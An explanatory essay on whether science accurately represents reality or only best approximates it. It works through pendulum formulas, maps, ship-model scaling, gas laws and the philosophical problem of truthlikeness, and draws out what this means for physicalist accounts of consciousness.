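# Whether scientific descriptions accurately represent reality or best approximate it, and what this means for physical explanations of consciousness

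## What the two phrases say

A scientific theory or model describes some part of the world, such as the solar system, an atom or a brain, which philosophers call its target. People who want to praise the best of these descriptions can say that reality "is accurately represented" by our best science, or that reality "is best approximated" by it. The choice usually doesn't matter until someone draws a further conclusion from the praise, such as one about consciousness. According to *Nonphysicalist Theories of Consciousness*, most theorists today take consciousness to be purely physical, mainly because modern science seems to support that view strongly. How much support science can give depends partly on how well it describes the world, and the two phrases make different claims about that.

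ISO's *Geographic information* (2022), an international standard for map data, defines accuracy as the closeness of a measured result to the true value. To call a description accurate is to claim that it comes close enough, in stated respects and within a stated margin. The word "represented" alone implies much less because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) points out, a misrepresentation is still a representation. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, in which electrons sit in a ball of positive charge, represents the atom even though it is wrong.

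Calling a description "approximate" means that it differs from the truth, though perhaps only slightly. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, uses "approximation" for an inexact description of a target, and the word has that sense here. A description can be both accurate and approximate, because "accurate" means that it is close enough to the truth. For example, a figure accurate to within 1% is usually inexact.

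Calling a description the "best" approximation of reality ranks it above the available alternatives but leaves open how close it is to reality. A description could represent reality "accurately" even if it were the only one ever made, because accuracy doesn't depend on a comparison with other descriptions.

Neither phrase specifies the respects in which the description holds, and "reality" covers a great deal. Norton shows why this matters with the example of a clay brick, which is a good stand-in for a wooden block if the question is how the block stacks, but a bad one if it is whether the block floats.

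### A pendulum formula

School physics gives the period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing out and back, as T = 2π√(L/g). L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula comes from a deliberate simplification. The equation of motion for the pendulum's angle θ is

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

which has no simple solution. For small angles (in radians) sin θ is nearly equal to θ, and putting θ in its place gives an equation that a first-year student can solve. The exact period for a pendulum released at an angle θ₀ from the vertical is

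T = 4√(L/g) ∫ dφ / √(1 − k² sin² φ), with φ running from 0 to π/2 and k = sin(θ₀/2).

No combination of elementary functions equals this integral, but a computer can evaluate it to any precision, so one can calculate the school formula's error precisely. Lima and Arun did this in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*. The school formula always gives too short a period. Its error passes 0.1% at a release angle of about 7 degrees and 0.5% at about 16 degrees.

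At 20 degrees the formula's period is about 0.8% too short. For a pendulum one metre long, that means 2.006 seconds where the true figure is 2.021. At 90 degrees the true period is 2.368 seconds, about 18% longer than the formula's. (Measured against the true period, the same gap is 15.3%.)

The formula is accurate at 20 degrees if the allowed error is 1%, but not if it is the 0.1% that Lima and Arun give as the typical error of a stopwatch measurement. A clockmaker who trusted the formula at that angle would build a clock that loses about eleven minutes a day, which may be why the makers of old astronomical clocks kept the swing under 1.5 degrees. Norton doubts that any single standard could settle such cases, since a 10% error can be excellent for one purpose and far too large for another.

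In 1749 Bernoulli found a more accurate formula, which multiplies the school formula by (1 + θ₀²/16). A student who rounds π to 3 would get a less accurate one, T = 6√(L/g).

| Release angle | School formula | Bernoulli's correction | π rounded to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.8% too short | less than 0.01% too short | 5.2% too short |
| 90° | 15.3% too short | 2.2% too short | 19.1% too short |

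With a margin of 1%, the school formula is accurate at 20 degrees, but it isn't the best available, because Bernoulli's is far closer. At 90 degrees, the school formula is far from accurate, but it is the best available if the only other candidate is the student's rounded one. So being accurate and being the best available don't imply each other. If Bernoulli's formula is added to the candidates at 90 degrees, the school formula is no longer the best, although nothing about it or the pendulum has changed. Whether it is accurate to within 1% doesn't depend on which other formulas are considered.

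Whether a description is approximately accurate depends as much on the question asked as on the margin of error allowed. At a release angle of 45 degrees, the formula's period is less than 4% too short, but the error accumulates. *Finding the period of a simple pendulum* (2018) shows that after about 13 swings the prediction is half a period out, so the formula puts the bob at one end of its arc when the bob is really at the other. For a one-metre pendulum, this takes under half a minute. The formula also implies that a wide swing takes exactly as long as a narrow one, which is wrong at every angle, however small, because the wider swing takes longer.

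The example is too convenient in one respect, because the pendulum formula can be compared with something very near the truth. The "true" period in these comparisons comes from the exact integral, but even that integral describes a bob on a massless rigid rod with no air around it. Norton would call this imaginary pendulum an idealization, meaning a different, simpler system, some of whose properties describe the real one inexactly. Lima and Arun hung a dense lead cylinder on sewing thread and timed it with a laser to get measurements close to the ideal values at large angles. Nobody has a similar standard of comparison for the universe, which is one reason philosophers have found it hard to define how close a whole theory is to the truth.

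### Error and omission

The faults discussed so far have all been errors, or false claims about the target. A description can also fall short by leaving something out. A street map that puts a road one block too far east contains an error, while one that omits hills may contain no errors but could still lack information a cyclist needs.

Mapmakers distinguish the two in their quality checks. The American standard described in the U.S. Geological Survey's *Map Accuracy* requires that 90% of the points tested lie within a fiftieth of an inch of their correct place on the map, which is 40 feet on the ground at the Survey's usual scale of 1:24,000. Surveyors pick 20 points, typically crossroads, and measure their true positions on the ground. The test covers only well-defined points, so it exempts the edges of woods and the boundaries between soils. The rule for heights applies only to maps with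 contour lines. A map without them could therefore omit the mountains around a town and still pass if the streets were in the right place. ISO also lists completeness and positional accuracy as separate elements of quality.

Ordnance Survey's *Data measures* defines an omission as the absence of a feature that the product's specification calls for. By that definition, the absence of hills from a street map is not an omission if the specification doesn't call for them. This report uses the word more broadly, to mean anything about the target that a description leaves out, whether or not its makers meant to include it.

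A harder problem is that leaving something out can sometimes amount to a claim. Suppose a map has mountain symbols north of a river and none to the south, but there are mountains on both sides. Most people would call the map inaccurate. Rescorla, in *Predication and cartographic representation*, discusses this reaction as the "Absence Intuition", the idea that if a marker appears somewhere on a map, its absence elsewhere signifies that the feature is absent there. The philosopher Ben Bronner disagrees. As Futility Closet's *Maps and Symbols* (2022) reports, he observes that the sentence "there are mountains north of the river" stays true whatever lies to the south. A map that marks only some national capitals also strikes people as incomplete, but nobody infers that the missing capitals don't exist. Bronner attributes the intuition to people confusing what a map conveys with what it literally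 represents.

Whoever is right about maps, the blank southern bank becomes an error if the mapmaker prints "all mountains shown" in the margin. Similarly, leaving out a feature of the world doesn't make a scientific theory's claims false, until somebody adds that the theory covers everything there is. If the feature is real and nothing in the theory accounts for it, that added claim is false, even if every equation in the theory is correct.

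### Scientific realism

Scientific realism is the view that our best theories give us knowledge of the world, including the parts nobody can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* breaks it into three commitments. The first is that the world science investigates exists independently of minds. The second is that scientific claims should be read literally, so a statement about protons is true or false as it stands and isn't shorthand for a statement about instrument readings. The third is that these claims, read literally, amount to knowledge of unobservable things like protons as well as observable things like planets.

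A realist can describe reality as either "accurately represented" or "best approximated" by scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises realism as the view that our best theories are "true or approximately true", and many realists concede that even some of the best are probably false, strictly speaking. Using "best approximated" would conflict with realism only if it meant that a theory fits the observations better than its rivals do, with no claim about what lies behind those observations. Philosophers also disagree about whether to be realists and which theories count as the best.

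Some realists believe a theory's account of structure, meaning the relations among things, but withhold belief from its account of what the things are. A metro map describes structure in this sense, because it shows the order of the stations and the connections between lines but not what any station is like inside.

The intrinsic nature of a thing is what it is like in itself, apart from its relations to other things. Physics describes an electron's charge by how the electron attracts and repels other particles. Philosophers disagree about whether charge also has an intrinsic nature and, if so, whether physics could ever describe it.

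### Physicalism and consciousness

Physicalism is the view that everything is physical or is fixed by what is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains the "fixed by" part with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture made of dots may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and two pictures could not differ in symmetry without differing in their dots. Physicalists hold that minds, societies and living things relate to the physical facts in roughly this way, though they disagree about the exact formulation.

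Phenomenal consciousness is experience as it is for the one who has it, such as how pain feels or how red looks. It differs from the behaviour that goes with it. A bystander can see and film a wince, but not the pain, or at least not in the same way.

Some physicalists identify conscious states with particular kinds of brain activity, and others with a kind of information processing that the brain carries out. Researchers look for an explanation of consciousness in the same places. Ney (2020), in *The Fundamentality of Physics*, mentions information integration, ion channels and resonant frequencies, and asks why it is reasonable to look there. Ney finds a working assumption behind such searches and discusses it under the heading "completeness physicalism". Completeness means that nothing is omitted, which neither "accurately represented" nor "best approximated" implies.

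If physics accurately represents reality, we still have to ask in which respects it is accurate. A physical description of a brain in pain might be correct in every claim it makes and yet not include how the pain feels. The feeling may be a further fact, like the hills missing from the street map, which no amount of studying the streets would reveal. Or the physical facts may already determine the feeling, as the dots determine the symmetry of the dot picture even though no list of dots includes it.

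Suppose instead that physics is only the best approximation of reality. Then we have to consider what it gets wrong as well as what it leaves out. The school formula for pendulums is wrong in general but good enough for a clock with a narrow swing. Are the errors in present physics also too small to matter for a brain? And if physics is only better than its rivals, is that enough to support a conclusion about what consciousness is?

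## What makes a scientific representation accurate

In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg (2022) distinguish what makes a thing represent a target at all from what makes it represent the target accurately. They illustrate the difference with an empty barrel. A shipbuilder who had never seen a certain ocean liner, and had no plans of it, might use the barrel as a model of it. The barrel would be a bad model because it isn't shaped like a liner, but it would still represent that liner.

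A scientific representation lets people draw conclusions about its target, although those conclusions may be false. Standing for the target isn't enough. The word "atom" stands for atoms, but nobody could learn anything about atoms by studying the word. Ptolemy's model of the solar system, in which the sun and planets circle the Earth, gives the wrong orbits but predicts fairly well where a planet will appear in the night sky. Nguyen and Frigg note that navigators and surveyors still use the model.

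### Isomorphism and similarity

The strictest account of accuracy requires an exact match of structure, which mathematicians call an isomorphism. Two things are isomorphic if their parts can be paired one to one, with none left over, so that parts of one stand in a relation exactly when their partners stand in the corresponding relation. Nguyen and Frigg give the example of a family of three (a grandfather, his daughter and her son) and three books of different lengths. Pairing the son with the shortest book, his mother with the middle one and the grandfather with the longest makes "is a descendant of" correspond exactly to "has fewer pages than", although people and books have almost nothing else in common.

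Matching can't be what makes one thing represent another. If it were, every target would also represent its model. Misrepresentation would also be impossible, because a model that failed to match its target wouldn't represent it at all. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail isn't a picture of Churchill, because the ant has no connection with him and nobody meant it as one. Defenders of matching accounts therefore now say that a model represents a target when a user proposes that the two match, and that the model is accurate if they do.

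This still doesn't settle which structure the model has to match. The family has one structure based on descent and another based on who plays a musical instrument, and a model could match either without matching both. Someone has to choose the parts and relations before comparing the model with the family. Some very useful models also can't match their targets exactly. Physicists use the Ising model to study sudden changes such as a metal becoming magnetic, and they usually give it infinitely many sites. A metal bar has finitely many atoms, so they can't be matched one-to-one with the sites.

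Similarity is a looser standard, but it is too loose without restrictions. A mug and a dog are similar if both are in East London. The philosopher Ronald Giere therefore held that a claim of similarity has no content until someone specifies in what respects and to what degree the two things are similar. A model is then accurate if it is similar enough to its target in the ways its user proposed.

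Many representations are accurate without being similar to their targets in the relevant respect. On the London Underground map, a light blue line stands for the Victoria line, but light blue doesn't resemble anything that distinguishes the Victoria line from the others. The link is a convention that passengers must know to read the map correctly. Engineers also depend on differences between a model and its target.

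### A model ship and its key

William Froude, a nineteenth-century British engineer, worked out how to predict a ship's resistance in water from tests on a small model. Take a model with the same shape as the ship and a hundredth of its length. It might seem that one should tow the model at the ship's intended speed and multiply the measured resistance by 100. Both steps would be mistakes. Froude found that the model makes the same pattern of waves as the ship only at a lower speed:

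V(model) = V(ship) × √(L(model) / L(ship)),

where V is speed and L is length. If the ship is to sail at 20 knots, the engineer should tow the model at 2.

Resistance has two main parts, friction with the water and the force needed to make waves. Froude dragged planks of different lengths and finishes through a tank and derived a formula for friction, R = f S V^1.825, where S is the wetted surface area, V is the speed, and f depends on the hull's length and roughness. Wave-making resistance at matching speeds is proportional to the amount of water the hull displaces. For hulls of the same shape, that amount grows with the cube of the length, so the ship's wave-making resistance is 100³, or a million, times the model's.

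Suppose the model meets a total resistance of 1.5 newtons at 2 knots and, by the formula, 1.2 of those are due to friction. The remaining 0.3 newtons come from making waves, so the ship's wave-making resistance is a million times as much, or 300,000 newtons. The engineer then uses the formula to calculate the ship's own friction and adds it. Multiplying the model's total resistance by 100 would have given only 150 newtons.

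A defender of similarity can reply that the model and the ship share a shape and a wave pattern. Nguyen and Frigg accept this, but answer that calling the reasoning "similarity" afterwards doesn't tell the engineer what to multiply by. The engineer has to work out the ship's resistance at sea from a quite different resistance in the tank.

Mauricio Suárez's inferential account can accommodate the ship because its requirements are weaker. According to Suárez, a model represents a target if people direct it at that target and if competent, informed people can draw conclusions about the target from it. The model is accurate to the extent that those conclusions are true. The account doesn't restrict how people get from model to conclusion, so Froude's conversions are as acceptable as any others. But it doesn't explain why they work and multiplying by 100 doesn't, and Suárez thinks there is no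 deeper explanation at this level of generality. Gabriele Contessa objected that this makes successful reasoning from models as mysterious as soothsaying. In Contessa's alternative, users pair each relevant part and property of the model with one in the target, which again raises the problem of infinite models.

Nguyen and Frigg's own account, DEKI (denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation), keeps Suárez's standard of accuracy but adds the steps that lead from a model to a claim about its target. In the towing tank, the wooden hull denotes a particular ship. The test exemplifies the hull's resistance, meaning that it displays and highlights this property, while the hull's colour plays no part. A key, here Froude's set of conversions, turns the model's resistance into a value for the ship. The engineer then imputes this value to the ship, and the representation is accurate if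 the ship's resistance has that value.

On this account, a model is accurate or inaccurate only together with its key. The same wooden hull gives a good prediction with Froude's conversions and an absurd one with the naive multiplication. This seems right, but Nguyen and Frigg allow almost any operation to serve as a key and leave it to scientists to supply one in each case. A sufficiently contrived key could make even the barrel accurate, for instance by ignoring the barrel's resistance and substituting the ship's true figure. There has to be some independent reason to trust the key, and Froude's experiments gave him one. Anyone who says that physics accurately represents reality should therefore say which claims about reality they take from the equations, and why that reading is trustworthy.

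### Leaving factors out and distorting them

The claims people take from a model can leave something out or get something wrong. Chakravartty (2006), in *Truth and Representation in Science*, argues that being close to the truth means something different in each case. Chakravartty uses "abstraction" for leaving out factors that affect the target, and "idealization" for describing a factor as different from how it is. Since Norton uses "idealization" for a simpler system that stands in for the target, "distortion" is a clearer word for what Chakravartty means.

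Chakravartty's example of abstraction is a pendulum model that leaves out air resistance. The model is incomplete for a pendulum in a room, but it could be exactly true of one in a vacuum. Newton's derivation of Kepler's laws of planetary motion involves a distortion, because it treats the sun as stationary. By Newton's own theory, the planets pull on the sun and move it slightly. Only an object with infinite mass would stay still. Newton knew that the sun was not such an object, and none exists.

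For pure abstractions, Chakravartty measures closeness to the truth by comprehensiveness. The more of the relevant factors a description includes, the closer it is. Where there is distortion, closeness depends on how far the described factors differ from the real ones, and adding more factors doesn't cure that. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R a constant. It treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. The van der Waals equation,

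(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

corrects for the attraction with the constant a and for the molecules' size with b. For one mole of carbon dioxide in 25 litres at 300 kelvin (27 °C), the two equations give pressures within half a percent of each other, both close to ordinary atmospheric pressure. If the same gas is squeezed into one litre, the ideal gas law gives 24.9 bar and the van der Waals equation 22.4, which is much nearer the real value.

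Comprehensiveness and low distortion both bring a model closer to the truth, but there is no obvious way to combine them. Suppose that five factors affect the flow of a river. One model describes only three of them, but perfectly, while another includes all five but gets each one 10% wrong. Chakravartty treats comprehensiveness and distortion as separate dimensions, so which model is closer to the truth depends on how much each factor matters to the person asking, although some philosophers have looked for a formal measure that would settle such comparisons.

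The line between omission and distortion is disputed. In *Models and Theories*, Frigg considers a teacher whose model of a playground swing ignores both friction and the blue colour of the seat. Ignoring the colour is harmless because the model doesn't deal with colours at all. But the model does deal with forces, and leaving out friction gives the wrong total force. Frigg therefore counts the missing friction as a distortion, and uses "abstraction" only for cases where a model leaves out a whole kind of property, such as colour.

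Chakravartty could answer that the frictionless description is exactly right for a frictionless swing. That is true, but the teacher wants to know about the swing in the schoolyard. Newton's second law relates acceleration to the total force, so leaving out a force makes the prediction false, not just incomplete. Frigg's distinction seems better for models meant to include everything of a certain kind.

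This affects what we should say about consciousness. If the way pain feels is like the colour of the seat, physics can leave it out without error. But if the feeling affects how neurons behave, in addition to the forces physicists already include, then it is like friction, and leaving it out would make the physical account of the brain's behaviour wrong as well as incomplete. Precise enough measurements of neurons could in principle reveal the error.

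### Approximations without a system behind them

Norton distinguishes approximation from idealization by asking whether a second system comes into the story. Consider a body that falls from rest through thin air. If the drag is proportional to its speed v, with k measuring the drag per unit of mass, then at time t

v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

When kt is small, v = gt is a good approximation for the real body. It is also exactly true of an imaginary body falling in a vacuum, which is an idealization. Norton shows that some good approximations are not exactly true of any simpler system like this.

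Take a sphere of radius r and let it grow. Its surface area is 4πr² and its volume is 4πr³/3, so the ratio of surface to volume is

4πr² ÷ (4πr³/3) = 3/r.

The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3 when the radius is 1, 0.3 when it is 10 and 0.003 when it is 1,000. The ratio tends to zero as the sphere grows without limit, but no sphere could have a ratio of zero. Such a sphere would have to be infinitely large, which is impossible. A sphere consists of all the points at a certain distance from a centre, and no point in space is infinitely far from any other.

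Zero is a good approximation of the ratio of surface area to volume for very large spheres if one measures the error as a difference. As a percentage of the true ratio, the error is always 100%. Zero describes each of these spheres inexactly, since no possible sphere has a ratio of zero.

Norton compares the sphere with two shapes that do have an infinite counterpart. Both start as a sphere of radius 1. One becomes a capsule as a lengthening cylinder separates its two rounded ends. The other stretches in one direction into a cigar-shaped ellipsoid. In both cases the infinite shape is a cylinder with a ratio of surface area to volume of 2.

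| Growing shape | Ratio that it approaches | Ratio of the infinite shape |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0 | No such shape |
| Capsule | 2 | 2 |
| Ellipsoid | 3π/4, about 2.36 | 2 |

The infinite cylinder is a good idealization of a long capsule but a poor one of a long ellipsoid. However long the ellipsoid becomes, the cylinder's surface-to-volume ratio is about 15% too low, because stretching an ellipsoid doesn't remove the taper along its whole length.

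Physicists face the same choice when they treat a gas or a crystal as if it had infinitely many parts, which often simplifies the mathematics. Norton considers a row of masses joined by springs, a simple model of a crystal. Any finite row conserves energy, and its starting state determines what it will do. An infinite row that obeys the same laws can start moving with no cause and no source of energy. The infinite row therefore misrepresents a real crystal, but the values that finite crystals approach as they get larger may still be excellent approximations. A physicist can use those values without assuming that the crystal is infinite.

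Before relying on an idealization, scientists need some reason to think that the simpler system behaves like the real one. Nguyen and Frigg illustrate this with a film stunt in which a car jumps across a half-open Tower Bridge. They model the car as a sphere moving in a vacuum. They report that the path with air resistance provably gets arbitrarily close to the path without it as the resistance shrinks. Since a car at about 50 km/h meets little resistance, the vacuum path should be close to the real one. But they would need similar arguments for the car's shape and the bridge's surface, which they concede is unrealistic. In practice, scientists rely on background knowledge and on the past success of such models.

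Norton's distinction also affects what a realist can say about a theory that has turned out to be false. Caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, had real successes. Norton suggests that antirealists regard the theory as a mere approximation, an inexact description in which "caloric" refers to nothing. A realist can regard it as an idealization, in which "caloric" refers to what physicists now call heat, but only in situations where heat and work don't turn into each other. Similarly, saying that physics "best approximates" reality may mean only that its descriptions are close. It doesn't follow that physics exactly describes some simpler world, or that everything in the equations corresponds to something in our world.

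### Understanding from distorted models

If some of the most useful models are badly distorted, perhaps we should not judge them by their accuracy. Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, grants that the best scientific models and theories misrepresent their targets pervasively, including in features that affect the result. One of Rice's examples is the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics, which describes an infinite, randomly mating population with no natural selection, mutation, migration or overlap between generations. Practically no real population fits this description, yet biologists learn something important from the model.

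Suppose a gene comes in two versions, A and B, and A makes up a share p of the copies in the population and B makes up the rest, q. Each offspring receives one copy from each parent. With random mating, a share p² of the offspring have two copies of A, 2pq have one of each and q² have two of B. If p is 0.6, these shares are 36%, 48% and 16%. The share of A in the new generation is 0.36 plus half of 0.48, which is 0.6 again, so the proportions stay the same from then on. This result removed a worry for Darwin's followers, who had thought that inheritance blends the parents' traits and would gradually wear away the variation that natural selection needs.

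In *Truth and Reality*, Potochnik uses the ideal gas law to argue more generally that explanations needn't be true, and that the understanding they give needn't be either. The law can explain the behaviour of a gas without being entirely true of it. It often explains that behaviour better than the more accurate van der Waals equation, whose extra detail doesn't help the person asking. The law's assumption that molecules are points that don't interact may also be essential to the explanation without being close to true. Catherine Elgin reaches the same conclusion in *True Enough*, which Rice discusses. For Elgin, an effective model is a fiction that highlights an important feature of its target by sharing that feature.

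These are good reasons not to judge a model by whether all its assumptions are true, but weaker reasons to give up on accuracy altogether. Rice's own reply to Elgin shows why, by separating a model's assumptions from what scientists learn by using it. To understand planetary motion, for example, someone must have mostly true beliefs about it, including beliefs about what would happen if the Earth were much lighter. A biologist who came away from the Hardy–Weinberg model believing that real populations are infinite would have misunderstood it. The biologist should learn that inheritance alone doesn't use up variation, which is true.

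Rice's "most" is vague, since Rice sets no fixed percentage and lets some beliefs count for more than others, depending on the context. But Elgin's position also requires some truth, because the model and the target have to share the feature that the model highlights. Potochnik holds that scientists gain knowledge of causal patterns, such as the way a gas's pressure depends on its volume. A single phenomenon contains many such patterns, so knowing one of them doesn't give a person a complete and true account of the gas. Potochnik still requires claims about the pattern to be approximately true. If halving the volume of a balloon didn't roughly double the pressure at a constant temperature, the ideal gas law wouldn't explain anything about the balloon.

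The Hardy–Weinberg model is also more accurate than its assumptions suggest, at least about whether variation survives. In standard population genetics, a randomly mating population of N individuals loses on average about 1/(2N) of its variation per generation by chance alone, where variation is usually measured as the share of individuals expected to have two different versions of a gene. A population of 10 loses half its variation in about 14 generations, while a population of a million takes well over a million generations to do so. So for a large population, the model's prediction that chance won't remove the variation is very nearly right over any period that most biologists care about, even though the infinite population it assumes is impossible.

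Realists therefore judge a model's accuracy by the conclusions people draw from it rather than by its assumptions, as Nguyen and Frigg also do. This works well when scientists know which assumptions to discard. Nobody who uses the ideal gas law concludes that real molecules have no size, because scientists have better theories of molecules. The most fundamental physics has no better theory to check it against, so it is much harder to tell which features of its equations describe the world and which only make the calculations work.

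## How closeness to the truth can be measured

Even the theory that best approximates reality is probably false in some detail, and so are the theories ranked below it. To rank them, we need a way to compare how close false theories are to the truth.

Closeness to the truth is easy to measure for a single number. The solar system has eight planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out that the claim that it has nine is false, but much closer to the truth than the claim that it has nine billion. The pendulum formulas were also easy to rank, because each gave one number and the true number was available. Whole theories are harder to rank because each makes many claims, and two false theories may be right about different things.

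Karl Popper, who began work on this problem in the early 1960s, believed that science aims at the truth, that its theories are nearly all false, and that it makes progress anyway. These beliefs fit together only if one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes Popper's remark that Einstein sometimes wanted to call his own theory of gravity untrue but a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

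Popper called closeness to the truth verisimilitude, and most philosophers now call it truthlikeness. It means closeness to the whole truth about some subject, so omissions count against a theory as well as errors. Truthlikeness differs from probability. "There are zero or more planets" is certainly true, so it has the highest possible probability, but it has very little truthlikeness because it gives no information about the number of planets. "There are nine planets" has a probability of zero but a good deal of truthlikeness. Truthlikeness also differs from vagueness. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness*, Alan is exactly 179 cm tall. The claim that he is exactly 178 cm tall is false, but it is closer to the truth than the vague claim that he is tall.

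### Popper's definition and why it fails

Popper's definition compares the consequences of two theories, meaning everything that follows logically from each. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences, has no false consequences that B lacks, and either adds at least one true consequence or avoids at least one of B's false ones.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that a theory containing any false sentence cannot be closer to the truth than another theory in Popper's sense, even though his definition sounds like what anyone would mean by "closer to the truth". *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude* (Smith, 1984) also credits John Harris with this result.

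An example makes the proof easier to follow. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A is "cold, rainy and windy" and forecast B is "cold, dry and windy". A looks closer to the truth because it is right about the rain and B isn't.

A has a true consequence that B lacks, "it is rainy". But A also implies that it is cold, so it has the false consequence "it is rainy and cold". B lacks this consequence because it doesn't imply rain. So by Popper's definition, A is not closer to the truth than B.

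Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give the general argument in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*. Suppose a false theory A has a true consequence *a* that theory B lacks, and let *f* be any false consequence of A. Then A implies "*a* and *f*", which is false because *f* is false. B doesn't imply "*a* and *f*", because it would then also imply *a*. So whenever a false theory has a true consequence that another theory lacks, it also has a false consequence that the other lacks.

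A might still count as closer to the truth by avoiding one of B's mistakes. B implies that it is dry, which is false, and A doesn't. But because B implies that it is dry, it also implies the sentence "if it is cold, then it is dry". This sentence is true, because the weather is hot and in standard logic a conditional is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. A can't imply it, because A implies that it is cold, and the two together would imply that it is dry. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, and the definition fails again. In general, if *g* is a false consequence of B that A lacks, then "if *f*, then *g*" is a true consequence of B that A lacks.

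The argument works for any false theory A and any rival B, no matter how good A is or how bad B is. If general relativity is wrong in a single detail, then by Popper's definition it is no closer to the truth than the theory that the Earth is flat. It is also no closer than "either it is raining or it isn't", because that statement has no false consequences.

Popper was tempted to compare theories by their true consequences alone, but this makes progress too easy. "There are nine planets, and they are all made of green cheese" implies everything that "there are nine planets" implies, plus some further truths. One is the conditional "if there are nine planets, they are made of green cheese", which counts as true because there are eight planets. So anyone who knew a theory was false could bring it closer to the truth by adding arbitrary claims to it. Philosophers call this the child's play objection.

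Popper eventually decided that science didn't need a formal definition of closeness to the truth, a reaction that Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) calls disappointing. Johansson defends it, arguing that people could sensibly judge one country richer than another before economists invented national product per head, and that they needed this rough judgement to tell whether the new index was any good. This is a fair defence of the informal idea, which is enough for saying that Newton improved on Copernicus. The informal idea helps less when two theories each do better on different things, which is when people most need a ranking.

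### Comparing consequences or possible worlds

The Tichý–Miller proof depends on artificial sentences such as "it is rainy and cold" and "if it is cold, then it is dry". The consequence approach keeps Popper's idea but counts only relevant consequences. If only the basic claims about heat, rain and wind are relevant, "cold, rainy and windy" has two true consequences and one false one, while "cold, dry and windy" has one true and two false, so the first counts as closer to the truth, as it should.

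But counting only basic claims is too strict. The forecast "hot or rainy" implies neither that it is hot nor that it is rainy, so it would have no relevant consequences and count as empty, like a forecast that allows any weather. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner therefore also count suitable "or" statements. Their basic version ranks weather forecasts sensibly, but it never ranks a false theory above an empty truth. To correct this, they later gave the consequences numerical weights. Extending the approach from three weather words to the mathematics of a real theory is harder.

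Tichý and Risto Hilpinen proposed measuring closeness to the truth by the likeness between ways the world could be, rather than by comparing sentences. For example, if weather is described only by whether it is hot, rainy and windy, there are eight possible kinds of weather. The distance between two kinds is the number of features on which they differ. If the actual weather is hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" is at distance 1 and "cold, dry and still" is at distance 3.

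When a forecast leaves several kinds of weather open, Tichý averages their distances from the truth. "Hot and rainy" allows for wind or no wind, at distances 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5. A forecast that allows all eight kinds of weather can't be wrong, but its average is 1.5, so it is further from the truth than "cold, rainy and windy", at 1. The measure puts error and omission on one scale, which Popper's definition could not do.

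With averaging, oddly, a true forecast can come closer to the truth by becoming less informative. "Hot or dry" is true and rules out two of the eight kinds of weather, yet it averages 1.5, the same as the empty forecast. "Hot, dry or windy" rules out only one kind and averages about 1.43. Ilkka Niiniluoto prefers a measure on which a more informative truth is always closer. It adds the distance of the nearest possibility a forecast allows to the sum of the distances of all the possibilities it allows, then halves the total. But this gives "cold, dry and still" a distance of 3 and "cold and dry" a distance of 3.5, so adding the false claim that there is no wind improves the forecast.

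No agreed formula avoids all such results. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proves that the approaches are compatible, "but only just". If a strong version of the likeness approach must also meet Popper's requirement that more informative truths are always closer to the truth, the measure becomes trivial in the same way as Popper's. Still, the likeness measures all rank "cold, rainy and windy" as closer to the truth than "cold, dry and still", which is hard to dispute.

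### Minnesotan and Arizonan weather

Miller disagreed. He defined two new weather words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Together with "hot", these words can describe each of the eight kinds of weather exactly.

| Forecast | Features wrong | In Miller's words | Features wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
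| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The forecasts and the weather are the same in both halves of the table, but the ranking is reversed. On the likeness approach, translating a forecast can apparently change it from far from the truth to close to it, even though translation can't make a false forecast true.

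Logic alone doesn't favour either vocabulary. "Minnesotan" seems like a complicated compound to people who grew up with the word "rainy", but a person who grew up with Miller's words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and consider "rainy" the complicated one.

The problem isn't confined to yes-or-no features. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, gives an example that Popper published using a method of Miller's. Two theories predict two quantities, u and v, which might be the velocities of two objects. Now define two further quantities,

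p = v − 2u and q = 2v − 3u.

The definitions work equally well in reverse, since u = q − 2p and v = 2q − 3p.

| | u | v | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |
| Theory 2 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Theory 2 is closer to the truth about both u and v, but Theory 1 is closer about both p and q, even though anyone who knows one pair of values can calculate the other.

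### Which features should count

One reply is that some properties are more natural than others, or "carve reality at the joints". Rain wets the ground and fills rivers. A hot wet day and a cold dry one are both Minnesotan, but being Minnesotan gives them hardly any effects in common. If only natural properties count, "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth after all.

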